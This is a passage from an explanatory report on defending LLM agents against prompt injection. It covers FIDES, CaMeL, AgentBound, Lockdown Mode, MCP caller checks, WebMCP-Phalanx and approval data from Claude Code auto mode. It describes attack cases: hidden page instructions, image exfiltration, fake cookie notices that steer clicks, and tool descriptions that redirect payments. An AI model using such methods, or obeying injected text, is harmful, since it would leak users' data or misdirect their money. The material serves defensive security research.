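Finally, the planning model issues a tool call to send the second variable to Dana. The user's request determined the action and the recipient, so both are trusted. The policy can allow untrusted text in the body of a message, so Dana gets her summary. The hidden instruction may have made the summary false or empty, which FIDES doesn't prevent.

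If the planning model had opened the first variable and read the page itself, everything it did next would have counted as untrusted, and FIDES would have blocked the message. An address containing the notes would also have broken the confidentiality rule, because the owner of the receiving server could read the notes.

FIDES normally checks its rules only before tool calls, because Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless. The image leaks from ChatGPT and Bing Chat show that displaying a reply can also send data out. If an application loads images, its developer would need to apply the rules to replies too, which the design allows.

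#### Security and task completion

Both teams used AgentDojo, whose tasks take place in four simulated settings. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. The 21 succeeded because FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, but without the rules the planning model could still open a variable and obey what it read.

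The result of zero depends on correct labels. The team marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A developer protecting a real product doesn't have a list of the attacks to expect, and could label data as trusted when an attacker can change it.

The rules also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

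| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of rules, but far fewer than an agent with no rules. Some of the failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

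Other failures were intentional. Several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right actions depended on what the data said.

FIDES partly addresses this by allowing the quarantined model to be limited to a yes-or-no reply, for instance on whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy can then let the planning model act on the reply, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. An attacker could still choose the reply, and the team left this feature out of its experiment.

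FIDES also doesn't fully prevent an agent's behaviour from leaking private data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might be able to infer something about the data that influenced those calls. Paul's coffee shop and Radware's ZombieAgent used a leak of this general kind. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but thought it would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

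#### Successors in 2026

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out every branch in advance, including what to do if a cookie notice appeared. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

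A hostile page could not add actions to these plans, but it could influence which branch the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent opened the attacker's site when it tried to dismiss the notice. CaMeL's data policies can restrict who receives an email, but they would be hard to apply here because a click at some point on the screen could do almost anything. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against such steering to work only some of the time.

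Other successors address different limits of CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* checks plans before they run using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents. It reports that developers had to describe the format of every tool's results in advance, because the planning model writes its program without seeing those results. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive details of a tool call.

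#### The argument over strict separation

Supporters of strict separation argue that it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, because injected text can't give the quarantined model a tool it doesn't have. If a model only resists most injections, an attacker who tries many victims can still succeed against some of them.

The objection is that people want agents precisely for tasks that can't be planned in advance. A user may want an agent to work through a to-do list, fix the problem described in a bug report or follow an installation guide. In each case, text that someone else may have written has to determine what the agent does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper Willison welcomed, openly accepts this limitation. It presents constraining agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" as a worthwhile trade.

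Based on these figures, the objection seems partly temporary. Better planning models can complete tasks that GPT-4o failed through confusion, as o1 did in the travel setting. But tasks that require following instructions in untrusted text will still fail unless someone relaxes the rules. An agent that reads a company's email and can send messages benefits greatly from strict separation, and many of its tasks can be planned from the request alone. A coding agent that works only on public code has less to protect and would lose more functionality.

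### Isolation

Developers can also limit the damage by blocking the agent's access to anything it doesn't need, which doesn't require tracking data. The common methods block different routes to harm.

Running the agent in a separate account on the same computer can keep it out of the user's files. But programs in different accounts normally share localhost, so this alone would not have blocked AutoJack's connection to AutoGen Studio. A container can have its own localhost. A virtual machine also runs its own complete operating system, so a flaw in the host's operating system is less likely to let the agent escape.

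A network proxy is a server that all the agent's outgoing traffic must pass through. It can block traffic to unapproved destinations and keep a log that a manipulated agent can't alter. But if it approves whole domains, it has the same weakness as the allowlists that let data reach Google Forms and Webhook.site.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. If the configuration is too much trouble, people switch the sandbox off or open it too widely. In NemoClaw, for example, NVIDIA exposed Ollama to the network so that a sandboxed agent could reach it.

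#### AgentBound

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) designed *AgentBound* to reduce this work for MCP servers, which usually run with all the privileges of the user who starts them. It is modeled on Android's app permissions. Each server comes with a manifest file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves particular folders and web addresses, and a container blocks everything else.

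The team ran 14 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers from two public collections. It reports that AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight and missed those in five. The remaining server combined several attacks, only some of which AgentBound could block. In one of the eight, a maps server secretly switched to a different host, and the container refused the connection.

AgentBound missed attacks that stayed within the servers' permissions. One server offered to tell the time, but its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server's tool. Neither server did anything its manifest prohibited. An attack on a database server also succeeded, because the server needed database access to work.

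In the team's tests on a Mac and a Linux machine, running a server in the container added 0.09 to 0.43 seconds to its start-up time. Once the server was running, common operations such as reading a file took less than a millisecond longer on average. A user would hardly notice either delay, since the model takes much longer to respond.

Writing the manifests is a bigger obstacle, so the team had OpenAI models generate them from the source code of 296 popular servers. The paper's main accuracy figure, 80.9%, comes from asking the developers of 96 servers to check the results, but about three-quarters didn't answer. The figure matches 17 acceptances and four rejections, which is a small enough sample that it is a rough estimate at best.

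A more informative test compared the generated manifests with ones that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions about permissions. In six of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest granted a permission that the server didn't need, which weakens security. Most of the others were missing permissions, which would stop part of a server from working.

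A correct manifest can still allow a leak. Among the 296 servers, 83% needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. For these servers, protection depends on how narrowly the user limits the folders and addresses they can access.

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, compared 12 other defences for MCP with a list of 23 types of attack. None covered more than 34% of the list. They calculated that their own combination of defences covers 91%, but this is a theoretical count that they did not measure in a working system.

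#### Stored pages instead of live browsing

OpenAI offers stricter isolation for people with sensitive data. In ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, the agent can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*.

An agent that may open only known addresses can still reveal private text through its choice among them. If the agent reads stored copies instead, the attacker's server receives no requests, so the attacker learns nothing from the choice.

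OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT in ways that also make it much less capable. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, current in December 2026, the mode turns off Deep Research and agent mode and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. ChatGPT may also not display images in ordinary replies, and search results may be old or missing. OpenAI says the mode isn't meant for everyone.

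With Lockdown Mode on, hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and data can still leave through connected apps. In company accounts, the mode doesn't automatically disable these apps, so administrators must decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write data unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, the coding agent that leaked emails through Google Forms in April 2026. Someone who uses both products could easily assume that the setting covers both.

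### Checking who is calling

Isolation limits what a tool can do but not who can use it. For example, even an isolated server that holds the user's Slack login may accept requests from any program that can connect to it.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, examined 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software traces the code from where each server begins to carry out a request to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for a check on the caller along the way. If the code doesn't show whether the server checks the caller, the software calls the tool to see whether the server refuses.

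It classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure. Some had no check. Others checked only when the user first logged in, then accepted later requests from anyone. Huang and colleagues call this "caller identity confusion", another version of the confused deputy.

Some servers in the study use standard input and output, so a stranger can't reach them, and the researchers put these behind a proxy to test them. The figure therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could take over nearly half of all MCP servers. The researchers separately examined 87 popular MCP projects and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. That share is much lower, but still worrying for widely used software.

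Huang and colleagues say sandboxing is useful but doesn't fix the cause, since a sandboxed server still can't tell its callers apart. They recommend that a server tie the user's authorisation to one caller and one connection, then check on every request that both match. Their sample code identifies the caller by a name the caller supplies. A real server would need proof of the caller's identity, such as a secret key, because ClawJacked worked partly by letting a web page claim to be OpenClaw's command-line tool.

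The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance warns against token passthrough, in which a server accepts a login token issued for a different service and passes it on. It also advises developers to request only the permissions they need, which limits what a stolen token can do.

None of these checks stops a manipulated agent that the user has authorised, so authentication works best alongside limits on the agent itself.

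#### Tools offered by web pages

Identifying the caller is harder with WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. A shop could offer a checkout tool, but advertising and analytics scripts on the page run with the same origin as the shop's own code, so the browser gives them the same access. A hostile advertising script could remove or replace the checkout tool.

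*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the browser give each script a credential for every tool it registers, so that only a script with the right credential could change or remove the tool. In the paper's tests, attempts to replace or remove another script's tool succeeded 20 times out of 20 without this protection and never with it.

A script with valid credentials may still be hostile, because a hostile script gets valid credentials for its own tools. With credentials alone, instructions hidden in tool descriptions still manipulated the agent in 71 of 80 runs, about the same as with no defence. Lee and colleagues therefore added a quarantined model that reads descriptions and results before the main model does. Attacks through descriptions then failed in all 80 runs, and attacks through results succeeded in two.

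The agent completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack with this defence, compared with 61 of 80 when nobody attacked, a difference that could be due to chance. The defence did much worse against an attacker who knew the quarantined model's instructions and could see which attempts worked. This attacker got past it with 15 of 16 attacks, usually after a single rewrite, by moving the manipulation into the tool's name. The team thinks the browser should block all calls until it has checked every tool's name and description, and that websites should declare which scripts they trust.

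### Asking the user

WebMCP-Phalanx would ask the user to confirm only the most suspicious actions, though the team didn't test this step. A person can catch things that automatic rules can't, such as a permitted payment that nobody wanted. This only works if the request describes what will happen and the person reads it. The Antigravity user who approved a "visual debug token" could not have known that doing so would send a key to a stranger.

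Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best evidence on how carefully people read an agent's requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of permission requests. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do reject some kinds of request.

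Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than developers whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting auto mode, which replaces most requests with an automatic check. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if people are several times more careful with their own work, they would still miss many dangerous requests.

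An outside test gives little evidence of how much auto mode helps against prompt injection, because the Claude models tested already resisted nearly every attack without it. Across 720 attacks on each of three models, the average success rate was 0.09% without auto mode, or roughly two attacks in all. No attacks succeeded with auto mode on.

Auto mode relies on a model's judgement, so unlike FIDES's rules it can be wrong about an action it has been told to block. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, attacked it with deliberately difficult examples. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's experiment suggests that people review better when the agent hasn't already asked them to approve 50 routine commands.
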